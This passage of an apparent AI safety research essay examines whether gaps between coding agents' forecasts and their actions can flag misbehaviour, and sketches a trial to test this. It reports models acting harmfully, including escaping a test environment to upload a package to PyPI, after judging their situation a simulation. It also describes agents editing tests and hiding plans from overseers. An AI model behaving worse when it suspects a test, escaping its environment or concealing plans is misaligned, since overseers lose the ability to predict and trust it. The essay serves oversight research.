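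Anthropic's incidents point to the opposite problem, in which a model behaves worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model reasoned as though the situation were fake in some way. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. The test can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet or convinced themselves that it was a simulation too.

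A model's stated suspicion may not explain its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. The model then said that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. An overseer who predicted its behaviour from its stated beliefs would have wrongly expected a large improvement.

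Forecasts have a similar problem. A question that begins "suppose you were repairing a payment system" is obviously hypothetical, so the model may describe what it would do in an exercise and then act differently when the payment system looks real. The overseer should collect the forecast in the same setting as the job, with the same files, tools and signs of realism, so that the model's suspicion of being tested doesn't create a gap by itself. The overseer should measure the normal gap on real jobs that people have carefully checked afterwards.

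### What a direct trial would measure

Blandfort and Pawar, Kaddour and colleagues, and Anthropic all compared models' statements with what happened later. None tested whether the size of the gap separates misbehaving runs from honest ones, which it must do to work as an alarm.

A direct trial could give coding agents many repair jobs, some with a tempting shortcut. Before a random half of the jobs, the agent would forecast which files it would edit, whether it would touch the tests and what else its changes would affect. Before the rest, it would answer unrelated questions as a control. Reviewers who had not seen the forecasts would decide from a protected log which runs involved misbehaviour. The researchers could then calculate *h* and *f* separately for each kind of forecast.

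Some honest jobs should include surprises and changed instructions, because a trial without them would make false alarms look rarer than they are. Some of the tempting jobs should give the agent a reason to hide its plans, such as a rule that the overseer will cancel any job in which the agent forecasts that it will edit a test. The trial should also compare the gap alarm with a monitor that reads the log without any forecast. Anthropic says its newer monitors for escapes from a test environment reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. There is little point in collecting the forecast if it doesn't help find cases that such a monitor misses.

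The trial would have to be large. Researchers would need about 300 honest runs with no false alarms to be reasonably sure that the false alarm rate is below 1%. They would also need about 60 misbehaving runs to measure an 80% detection rate to within ten percentage points. An agent that cheats on 4.1% of jobs would need about 1,500 runs to produce that many, and an agent that cheats on 0.8% would need about 7,500. Researchers could save money by training an agent to cheat more often, but the training might also change how the agent describes itself, as it did in the models that Vaugrante and colleagues studied. The measured gap might then not apply to ordinary agents.
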